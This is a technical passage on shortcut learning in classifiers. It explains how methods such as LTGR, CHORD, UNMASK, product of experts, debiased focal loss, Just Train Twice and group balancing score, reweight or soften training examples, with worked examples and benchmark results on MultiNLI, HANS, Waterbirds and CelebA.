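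To find the words the model relies on, LTGR uses a technique called integrated gradients. The ordinary gradient shows how much a small change in the input would change the output, which can be misleading when a model is confident. Suppose the output depends on a single number $x$ through $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-10(x - 0.5)})$. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.07, so $x$ looks unimportant. Yet moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raised the output by 0.987. Integrated gradients average the slope over $m$ steps from a blank input $x'$ to the real one, and multiply the average by the distance:

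$$g(x) = (x - x') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f_y\big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}$$

In the one-number example this gives about 0.987, which is the whole rise. Du and colleagues take $f_y$ to be the probability of the correct label, use 50 steps and represent a blank word by zeros. BERT represents each word by 768 numbers, so they use the length of the resulting vector as the word's importance. A length has no sign, so a word that counts against the correct label can rank as high as one that counts for it.

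The score has two parts. The first, $u$, is 1 if either of the model's two most important words lies in the head, and 0 otherwise. The second, $v$, compares the model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the fully trained model. If both predict the same label, $v$ is the cosine similarity of their word importances, which is 1 when the importances have the same proportions. If they predict different labels, $v$ is 0. The shortcut degree $b$ is the sum of $u$ and $v$, divided by two so that it lies between 0 and 1.

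Take pair A, "The man is not playing anything", with made-up importances for five of its words:

| | man | is | not | playing | anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one epoch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

"Not" is the most important word at the end and lies in the head, so $u = 1$. If both models predict contradiction, then

$$v = \frac{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.09}{\sqrt{0.93}\,\sqrt{0.91}} \approx 0.95$$

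and $b$ is about 0.97. For pair B, "The man is making music", suppose the early model predicts neutral and the final one entailment, with "making" and "music" as the most important words. Both parts are then 0.

For pair C, "The man is not asleep", the early model probably predicts contradiction because of "not", and the final model gets it right, so $v = 0$. But if "not" is still one of the final model's two most important words, $u$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, compared with 0.05 from the bias-only model. LTGR would then partly suppress a counter-shortcut example. Du and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether only the word ranking for the correct label counts. If it does, pair C gets 0, because "not" is in the head for contradiction. The definition of $v$ also requires the two predictions to agree but not to be correct, so if both models called pair C a contradiction, it could get one of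 the highest scores in the dataset.

### How good the evidence for LTGR's score is

Du and colleagues report that the most important word lies in the head for 25.3% of MultiNLI training examples. At least one of the top two words does for 51.3%, and at least one of the top three for 66.0%. On FEVER the figures are 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%. They conclude that the models rely too much on head words.

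These numbers are hard to judge without a baseline. The head is 5% of the vocabulary, but it can make up much more of the text because stop words and punctuation are so common. If 30% of the words in a typical pair belonged to the head, picking words at random would give 30%, 51% and 66%, which is very close to the MultiNLI figures. The 30% is a guess, but the true share could easily be close to that, and the figures would then show no preference for head words.

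The location of the important words is better evidence. In MultiNLI the most important word is in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs, even though premises are usually longer. In FEVER the most important word is in the claim for at least 83.8% of examples with each label. This pattern would be expected if the model relies more on what annotators wrote than on the text they were given.

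To show that models learn shortcut examples first, Du and colleagues split the MultiNLI training set in half by their shortcut score and trained BERT on one half after the other, checking it ten times during the first epoch. When the high-scoring half came first, validation accuracy rose quickly and the loss fell. Accuracy then dropped and the loss rose as training moved to the low-scoring half.

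So the score separates easy examples from hard ones. This partly follows from its definition, since $v$ is high when a model already treats an example after one epoch as it will at the end. Du and colleagues also say that they kept BERT's weights fixed during the first epoch. If they did so here, only the small classifier on top of BERT was learning, and the curves are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The digit experiment is stronger evidence for early shortcut learning because it doesn't depend on a score. Still, when Du and colleagues shuffled LTGR's scores among the examples, accuracy on MNLI-hard fell below that of standard training, which suggests that the scores carry useful information.

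### Signals from inside the network and from other networks

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, look for overconfidence before the final layer. After training a network to detect disease, they attach a small linear classifier, or probe, to each of several intermediate layers. They measure a layer's confidence on a batch of images $\mathcal{X}$ by how far the probe's outputs lie from 0.5:

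$$C(\mathcal{X}) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |f(x) - 0.5|$$

Boland and colleagues found that shortcuts spread over the whole image affect the layers differently from shortcuts confined to one spot. A score based only on the final output can't show such differences. But $C$ is a total over many images, and they don't use it to score single examples. Each term in the total could serve as a score, but it would ignore the correct label. It therefore couldn't distinguish a confident mistake from a confident success, and would mix up examples like A and C.

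CHORD, which Li and colleagues introduced in November 2026, uses other networks to check what the main model finds difficult. Each network represents an image, text or recording as a list of features, and the average over a class is the class's centroid. In each network, CHORD marks example $i$ as an outlier if its features $z_i$ are closer to the centroid $\mu_u$ of some other class than to the centroid $\mu_{y_i}$ of its own:

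$$d_i = \|z_i - \mu_{y_i}\|^2 - \min_{u \neq y_i} \|z_i - \mu_u\|^2 > 0$$

An outlier in a single network may be a counter-shortcut example or just an unusual one. CHORD therefore returns to the main model's features, shrinks those in which the proposed outliers differ from the rest of their class, and checks which outliers move back to their own class. Suppose a waterbird on land has a squared distance of 5 to the waterbird centroid and 3 to the landbird centroid. If shrinking the background-related features changes these distances to 2 and 4, the background was probably why the bird was closer to the landbird centroid. When CHORD retrains the classification layer, it gives weight to such an example, and more if several networks support it, but gives no weight to a bird that stays with the wrong class.

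On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% with standard training to 89.1%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.8%. On MultiNLI, with groups defined by negation, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.1% to 75.3%. As a control on CelebA, Li and colleagues replaced the proposals of all six additional networks with random ones of the same size. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.3%, compared with 84.3% using the main model's proposals alone, so the other networks do contribute useful information. CHORD can only reweight what the main model has already represented, so it won't help if that model's features contain too little about the birds themselves.

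### Patterns that a person can read

UNMASK, published by Ravuru and Srivastava in August 2026, lists named shortcuts and records which ones each example contains, instead of giving the example a score between 0 and 1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains "never". UNMASK then runs the programs on the data and keeps a pattern only if it correlates with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

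A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it, so the next step is to edit the inputs. One language model rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops far enough on average, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses. The odds of one label were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", yet by this test neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on the pattern.

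Ravuru and Srivastava also tried UNMASK on movie reviews, where words like "awful" predict the label because they express it. The statistical filter accepted ten words in each of two datasets. Thirteen of these occurred often enough to test by editing, and none passed. This makes sense because an edit that removes "awful" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, which the classifier still recognizes. A word-count score like LTGR's can't distinguish words that express the label from shortcuts.

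Using the verified patterns as features for the bias-only model raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. The standard deviation over three runs was 4.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained only the last layer of BERT. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work had achieved with hand-labelled groups. Groups based on single words that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.2%. But when the team trained with a product of experts instead, UNMASK's patterns reached 66.0% and plain word statistics reached 69.3%, so which shortcut score works better depends on the training loss.

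A pattern must also be simple enough to write as a rule about the text, which excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. Some accepted edits also fail to keep the correct label (6 of 100 in an audit).

### Easy for a good reason

A weak model's success on an example doesn't prove that the main model solves it by the same shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar took validation examples that a bias-only model and an ordinary BERT both classified correctly, and compared the words the two models relied on. They deleted each word in turn, recorded how much each model's logit for the correct label changed, and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' changes. Two annotators also judged 1,000 cases by eye as similar or different. When a case they judged similar was paired with one they judged different, the similar case had the higher cosine similarity 93–97% of the time.

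On MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only model and BERT were both right on 54.8% of examples, but they relied on clearly different words in 32% of those. The share was also 32% with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. On FEVER, it was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for TinyBERT. In one MultiNLI pair, the bias-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis.

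Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving all these examples less weight wastes training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model with the examples restored. They also acknowledge that a main model that relies on different words may be using a different shortcut. And even if BERT eventually solves pair A by comparing the sentences, pair A may have strengthened the link between "not" and contradiction earlier in training. The differences between labels are easier to act on. On FEVER, the models differed most often when the evidence supports the claim and least often when it refutes it, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest suppressing the "supports" examples less.

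### Wrong labels look like counter-shortcut examples

Errors at the low end of the scale can do more damage. Suppose an annotator labels pair A "entailment" by mistake, and the bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.05, the same as for pair C. A method that concentrates on low-scoring examples will then train the main model heavily on the mistake.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports experiments on Waterbirds with 30% of the training labels flipped at random. The worst-group accuracy of AFR, which gives more weight to examples with a high loss, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

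Their own method, POTER, ignores the loss. It needs a small validation set with correct labels and known groups, from which it takes mostly examples where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. These form a reference set. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, and here the cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features. Within each class, POTER works out the cheapest way to turn the training data into the reference set. This yields a number $f_i$ for each training example, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example counted for more. The weights are

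$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes them more unequal. With $\tau = 1$, an example with $f_i = -1$ gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with $f_i = 1$. A landbird on land that somebody has mislabelled as a waterbird still doesn't look like the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. So does a typical waterbird on open water.

With 30% of the labels flipped, POTER kept 85.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.9% for KNN-RAD, an earlier method designed for noisy labels. When the researchers flipped 60% of the labels in the two minority groups and none elsewhere, POTER got 78.3% and KNN-RAD 7.5%. But POTER needs a validation set with group labels, so it doesn't solve the problem for shortcuts nobody has identified.

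### Several shortcuts at once

Real datasets usually contain more than one shortcut, and suppressing one can make a model appear to rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, an image benchmark with two shortcuts, the background and an object that often appears next to the car.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how it can happen in a simple linear model with two labels. Each feature $j$ points to the correct label with probability $\rho_j$ in training and gets a vote of $\log\frac{\rho_j}{1 - \rho_j}$. The model is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh the votes against it. Say the intended feature is right 85% of the time, negation 90% and word overlap 80%. Their votes are then 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. On examples where negation misleads and overlap helps, the total is

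$$1.73 - 2.20 + 1.39 = 0.92$$

and the model is right. Remove the overlap shortcut and the total drops to −0.47, so the model gets these examples wrong. Its reliance on negation seems to have grown, but the vote for negation is still 2.20. The model has only lost the overlap cue that happened to offset it.

Removing negation instead leaves the intended feature with a weight of 1.73 and overlap with 1.39, so the model is right whichever label overlap favors. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although individual groups can get worse. One only needs to remove the strongest shortcuts until the intended feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. Deep networks trained on images with several artificial shortcuts also lost accuracy in the groups where the theory predicts losses.

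"Removing" a shortcut here means training on edited examples in which the cue is random, rather than giving examples a lower weight. Faulty edits can undo the benefit. If a fraction $\delta$ of the edits change the correct answer but keep the old label, the intended feature's accuracy falls to $0.85 - 0.70\,\delta$. Once negation is removed, that accuracy has to stay above overlap's 0.80, so $\delta$ must be below about 7%. UNMASK's audit found 6 faulty edits in 100, a rate barely low enough for training in this example, although UNMASK uses its edits only for testing.

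When there are several shortcuts, a single score also can't show which of them is at work. "A man is not playing a guitar on a stage" contradicts the premise of the three pairs but repeats nearly all its words, so negation predicts the right label and overlap predicts the wrong one. A score based only on negation will be high, a score based only on overlap will be low, and a weak model that has learned both shortcuts could give almost any score.

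Weak models at least cover several shortcuts at once. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with confidence regularization and tested it on four other inference datasets. With scores for word overlap alone, accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two datasets and fell by 0.5 and 0.6 points on the others. With the shallow model's scores, it rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the idea that a score aimed at one shortcut can make a model less accurate where another shortcut matters.

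## Giving shortcut examples less weight in the loss

Once every training example has a shortcut degree, the simplest use for it is as a discount on that example's loss. Let $p_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that the main model and the bias-only model give to label $i$, and $p_y$ and $b_y$ their probabilities for the correct label. Clark and colleagues used this loss as a baseline:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)\log p_y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (1 - b_y)(p_i - y_i)$$

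The weight shrinks the whole gradient. When the main model still gives each label a probability of one third, the gradient on the correct logit in standard training is −0.667 for every pair. The weight reduces this to −0.067 for pair A, where $b_y = 0.90$, and to −0.633 for pair C, where $b_y = 0.05$.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* raises the weight to a power $\gamma$:

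$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

This is debiased focal loss. It adapts an older loss, focal loss, in which the weight depends on the model's own probability. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives standard training and setting it to 1 gives the weight above. The paper's default is 2, which cuts pair A's weight from 0.1 to 0.01. (The original formula lacks its minus sign; *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) has the correct version.)

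### Product of experts

A product of experts has no explicit weight. It multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the results to add up to 1, and applies cross-entropy to those:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i b_i}{\sum_k p_k b_k} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)_i, \qquad L = -\log q_y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - y_i$$

If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, $q$ equals $p$ and the example counts as in standard training. If it is certain and right, the gradient is zero. This table compares the gradients on the correct logit while the main model is still at one third for each label:

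| Loss | Pair A ($b_y$ = 0.90) | Pair B ($b_y$ = 0.33) | Pair C ($b_y$ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 |
| Weight 1 − b | −0.067 | −0.444 | −0.633 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | −0.007 | −0.296 | −0.602 |
| Product of experts | −0.100 | −0.667 | −0.950 |

Product of experts leaves the gradient on pair B unchanged, while both weights shrink it. On pair C, its gradient is larger than in standard training because the combined prediction is worse than the main model's own. The increase mainly lowers the logit for contradiction, the label the shortcut suggests. The gradient on that logit is +0.90, compared with +0.33 in standard training, while the gradient on the neutral logit drops to +0.05.

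None of these losses pushes down confidence in the correct label. The gradient on the correct logit is either $q_y - 1$ or a non-negative weight times $p_y - 1$, so it is never positive. He and colleagues describe product of experts as "unlearning" the shortcut through negative gradient steps, but by their own derivation the negative step can at most cancel the ordinary one. If the main model is already 97% confident on pair A because of the word "not", only other examples can lower that confidence, by weakening the link between "not" and contradiction.

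How much the weights weaken the shortcut depends on their balance. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with a negation word, ninety are contradictions and ten have other labels. Under standard training, a network that receives only the negation word learns to give contradiction a probability of 0.90. With the weight $1 - b_y$, the ninety contradictions count for 9 in total and the ten exceptions for 9.5, so the network settles at 9/18.5, or 0.49, and still favors contradiction, but much less. With $\gamma = 2$, the totals are 0.9 and 9.0, and the network settles at 0.09, which means it has learned the shortcut in reverse. A $\gamma$ of about 1.3 would bring the probability to one third, where the negation word carries no information about the label.

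Product of experts brings the main model's probability for contradiction to one third without tuning, because at that point ninety upward pushes of 0.10 exactly cancel ten downward pushes of 0.90. But this only works if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. If it gave contradiction 0.99 instead of 0.90, the main model would end up at about 0.04, again reversing the shortcut.

### Learning how far to trust the bias-only model

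Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. Let $x^b$ be the shortcut feature and $x^{-b}$ the rest of the input. If the two are independent once the label is known, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(y \mid x^b)}{p(y)}$$

When all labels are equally common, $p(y)$ is constant and can be dropped. The bias-only model supplies $p(y \mid x^b)$, and the main model should learn the remaining factor, which doesn't involve the shortcut.

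Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by adding two tokens to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The first token usually matched the label, and the last showed whether the first was reliable or random. The bias-only model used only the first token. On test examples where that token was random, a main model trained with product of experts gave the label the token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, compared with a third for a model that ignored the token. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's mistakes during training, and it kept doing so at test time, when the bias-only model was no longer used.

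Their remedy, learned-mixin, lets the main model set the bias-only model's influence for each example:

$$q = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The form of $g$ keeps it from going negative. The gradient on the main model's logits is still $q_i - y_i$. For pair A, when the main model gives the correct label a probability of one third, the gradient on that label's logit is −0.667 at $g = 0$ (standard training), −0.10 at $g = 1$ (product of experts) and −0.006 at $g = 2$. In the two-token experiment, $g$ averaged 1.91 where the starting token was reliable and 0.00 where it was random. The label suggested by a random token got 34.5%, close to the ideal of one third.

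The weakness is that the main model can set $g$ near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\text{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(u) = -\sum_j u_j \log u_j$$

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely. For pair A it falls from 1.10 at $g = 0$ to 0.39 at $g = 1$ and 0.04 at $g = 2$, so the penalty pushes $g$ up. On Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with misleading sentences added to the passages, $g$ averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

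Plain weights helped little in another synthetic test, where the added token matched the label only 3% of the time. The token therefore ruled out one label and left the other two about equally likely. The bias-only model gave nearly every correct label a probability of about 0.5, so nearly every example got the same weight. On test data with random tokens, reweighting reached 70.4%, barely above the 68.1% of standard training. Product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained on random tokens.

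### The original experiments

Schuster and colleagues set their weights from phrase counts, without a bias-only model. Each training example has weight $1 + \alpha_i$, with $\alpha_i \geq 0$. For each phrase in the claims, they calculate the weighted share of examples with each label. They then choose the $\alpha_i$ to minimize the largest share, with a penalty on large $\alpha_i$. In the example with ninety contradictions, each of the ten exceptions would need a weight of 18 to bring the contradictions' share down to a third.

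On FEVER, the share of "did not" claims labelled "refutes" fell from 83% to 35%. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the generated symmetric pairs but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary ones. ESIM, an older network, gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on the ordinary ones.

He et al. tried product of experts with several bias-only models. With a hypothesis-only model, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.3%, compared with 84.5% for standard training. With hand-made overlap features it was 81.7%, whereas deleting the examples those features solved instead reduced it to 51.7%. On the half of HANS where the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, product of experts with the same features raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 7.8 to 70.9 for plain overlap and from 0.4 to 41.2 where the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise. Decomposable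 Attention, a weaker network that ignores word order, lost 13 points on MultiNLI and reached an F1 score of only 27.1 on plain overlap.

The hypothesis-only model gave BERT the best plain-overlap score, 79.8, even though it can't detect overlap. This may be luck, since HANS scores vary a lot between training runs.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* trains the bias-only and main models at the same time, but keeps the bias-only loss from changing any layers they share. On FEVER, debiased focal loss raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test by 7.5 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points. Product of experts did not lower ordinary accuracy, which was 86.46% against 86.0% for standard training. (*Learning from others' mistakes* quotes the first figure as 84.46%, which would be a drop from standard training.) With InferSent, another older network, focal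 loss raised accuracy on the hard part of SNLI from 68.9% to 73.1% but lowered accuracy on the full test set from 84.2% to 73.5%.

The protection also applied only to the shortcut targeted in training. Models trained against the hypothesis-only shortcut did slightly worse than standard BERT on HANS, which tests for the overlap shortcut. Multiplying in the predictions of two bias-only models, one for the hypothesis and one for overlap, gave gains of 1.1 points on hard MultiNLI examples and 6.2 points on HANS.

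Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, build the bias-only model into BERT as a small classifier on top of the third of its twelve layers, where the network mostly represents words and syntax. An example gets the weight $1 - b_y$ if $b_y$ is above 0.8 and keeps its full weight otherwise, so pair B isn't suppressed. The small classifier in turn gives less weight to examples on which the main model's probability for the correct label is below 0.5, which keeps it focused on easy ones. The method also adds random noise to the words that the small classifier relies on most.

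Removing the main model's weights lowered accuracy on HANS from 71.2% to 62.8%, about the level of standard BERT. Removing the noise lowered it only to 68.6%, so most of the gain came from the weights. On FEVER, the full method improved both ordinary accuracy, from 85.6% to 86.9%, and accuracy on the symmetric test, from 55.1% to 63.8%. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 46.5%, still well below the score of about 69% for always answering "not duplicate".

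The best-documented comparison is BERT trained on MultiNLI and tested on HANS:

| Loss | Source | MultiNLI, standard → new | HANS, standard → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 − b | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Learned-mixin | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 |
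| Product of experts | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | *End-to-End Bias Mitigation* | 84.5 → 82.8 | 61.9 → 72.0 |
| Weight with threshold, plus noise | Ghaddar and colleagues | 84.5 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 71.2 |

The loss functions that improve accuracy most on HANS also tend to reduce it most on MultiNLI. The simple weight does as well here as the more elaborate ensembles. The researchers chose the settings for the two highest HANS scores and for the entropy penalty using out-of-distribution test results, so those figures are somewhat inflated.

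The ranking changes on other tasks. On VQA-CP, reweighting and product of experts added less than a point to standard training's 39.2%, while learned-mixin reached 48.7%, or 52.1% with the penalty. However, a model can also score well on VQA-CP by learning the reverse of the shortcut. On Adversarial SQuAD, learned-mixin with the penalty raised F1 from 42.5 to 51.8, but F1 on ordinary questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

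When the bias-only model is a general weak model instead of one built for a known shortcut, the losses suppress more examples and the cost rises. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on Quora questions using product of experts and their shallow model. On PAWS, F1 for non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4, but on ordinary questions F1 for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4. To limit the damage, they gradually flatten the bias-only probabilities during training:

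$$b_i \leftarrow \frac{b_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k b_k^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls steadily. At $\alpha = 0.8$, pair A's 0.90 becomes 0.83, and at $\alpha = 0$ all labels would have equal values, so training would be standard again. Lowering $\alpha$ brought F1 for ordinary duplicates back up to 80.7, but F1 for non-duplicates on PAWS dropped to 59.8. A bias-only model designed for the overlap shortcut did better on both, with 84.3 and 61.2.

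### Raising the weight of counter-shortcut examples

Instead of playing down pair A, a method can play up pair C. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased. The biased network uses generalized cross-entropy, whose gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^q$:

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

With $q = 0.7$, for example, an example that the network gets right with a probability of 0.90 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at 0.05 keeps 12%. The biased network therefore concentrates on what it already finds easy. The main network uses ordinary cross-entropy, CE, with the weight

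$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}} + \text{CE}_{\text{main}}}$$

Suppose the biased network has the same probabilities as the bias-only model in the running example, and the main network gives the correct label a probability of one third on each pair. Pair A then gets a weight of 0.09, pair B 0.50 and pair C 0.73. These weights change during training. Once the main network also reaches 0.90 on pair A, that pair's weight rises to 0.50.

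Nam and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose color matched the digit in 99% of the training images. On test images with unrelated colors, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 74.0%. When they trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, so the method depends on making that network as biased as possible. For hair color prediction on CelebA, the average of the groups' accuracies rose from 70.3% to 84.2%.

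Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure. They train a standard model for a limited number of epochs, collect the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong, and train a new model in which those examples count $\lambda$ times:

$$L = \lambda\sum_{i \in E} L_i + \sum_{i \notin E} L_i$$

The table gives their results as average accuracy / worst-group accuracy. Unlike the other methods, Group DRO uses the group label of every training example.

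| Test set | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 91.2 / 78.0 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 85.1 / 77.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 80.8 / 70.2 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 58.8 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

Just Train Twice needs group labels for validation but not for training. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with standard training (see table).

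The error set is also an imprecise way to find the worst group. On Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of the set. On MultiNLI the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, about twice its 1.0% share of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced every Waterbirds example in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so accuracy apparently depends on how many examples come from each group rather than on which ones the first model got wrong.

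### Plain group balancing

If the proportions are what matters, researchers with group labels can set them directly. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of doing so. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, and reweighting draws examples from small groups more often. If the ten exceptions among the 100 pairs with negation are five entailments and five neutral pairs, subsampling would keep five contradictions and discard 85, so "not" would no longer help predict the label.

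They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times and selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
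| Reweighted classes | no | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Reweighted groups | yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampled groups | yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Subsampling got the highest score on Waterbirds using 224 of the 4,795 training images. Just Train Twice did no better overall than balancing the classes, which requires no first model and no knowledge of the shortcut. Standard training scored 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in the earlier work by Liu and colleagues, so much of the apparent benefit of Just Train Twice there seems to come from a poorly tuned baseline.

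MultiNLI is the exception, where group DRO beats every other method by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset, because few examples contain a negation and the model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. During long training, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then fell with reweighted groups, but was more stable with subsampled groups.

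### As baselines in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) lists Schuster and colleagues' weights and product of experts among the defenses for the fact-verification dataset FEVER-Symmetric, but reports that a later method outperforms both. It also describes CLEVER, which trains a claim-only model and a full model separately, then subtracts the claim-only model's output from the full model's.

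Elsewhere, neither balancing nor product of experts is clearly better. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on CivilComments, balancing worked better with their verified patterns, while product of experts worked better with plain word statistics.

Some recent comparisons still use a weak baseline. Li and colleagues compare CHORD with standard training on CelebA, using figures for standard training identical to those in *Just Train Twice*. Compared with Idrissi and colleagues' 79.7%, CHORD's gain would be about 9 points instead of 42.

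*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* argues against selecting examples by their loss. Even with clean labels, the selection depends on the model and on how its training went. Wrong labels make this much worse for a method like Just Train Twice. Waterbirds has 240 counter-shortcut training images. If 5% of the training labels were wrong, there would also be about 240 mislabeled images, and a first model that relied on the background would put most of both groups in the error set. The second model would then give each mislabeled image in that set up to 100 times the weight of an ordinary image.

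## Softening the target labels of shortcut examples

Softening can lower the model's confidence on pair A because it sets the target for the correct label below 1, whereas giving the pair less weight only slows the rise in confidence. The two main softening methods, confidence regularization and LTGR, both get their targets from a teacher model and soften them with the same formula.

### Computing the softened target

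In confidence regularization, Utama and colleagues begin by fine-tuning BERT on the whole training set in the standard way. This teacher gives each training example a probability $\hat p_j$ for each label $j$. They raise the probabilities to the power $1-b$, where $b$ is the example's shortcut degree (for them, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label), and rescale the results to add up to 1:

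$$s_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

A new BERT, the student, then trains on the targets $s_j$ with ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers compute the targets once, before training starts, and the method has no strength setting to tune.

Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. At $b = 0.5$ the formula takes their square roots, 0.980, 0.173 and 0.100, and divides each by their sum, 1.253, which gives 0.78, 0.14 and 0.08.

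LTGR keeps part of the true label in the loss. With $H$ for cross-entropy, $y$ for the true label and $p$ for the student's probabilities, Du and colleagues use

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y, p) + \alpha\,H(s, p), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

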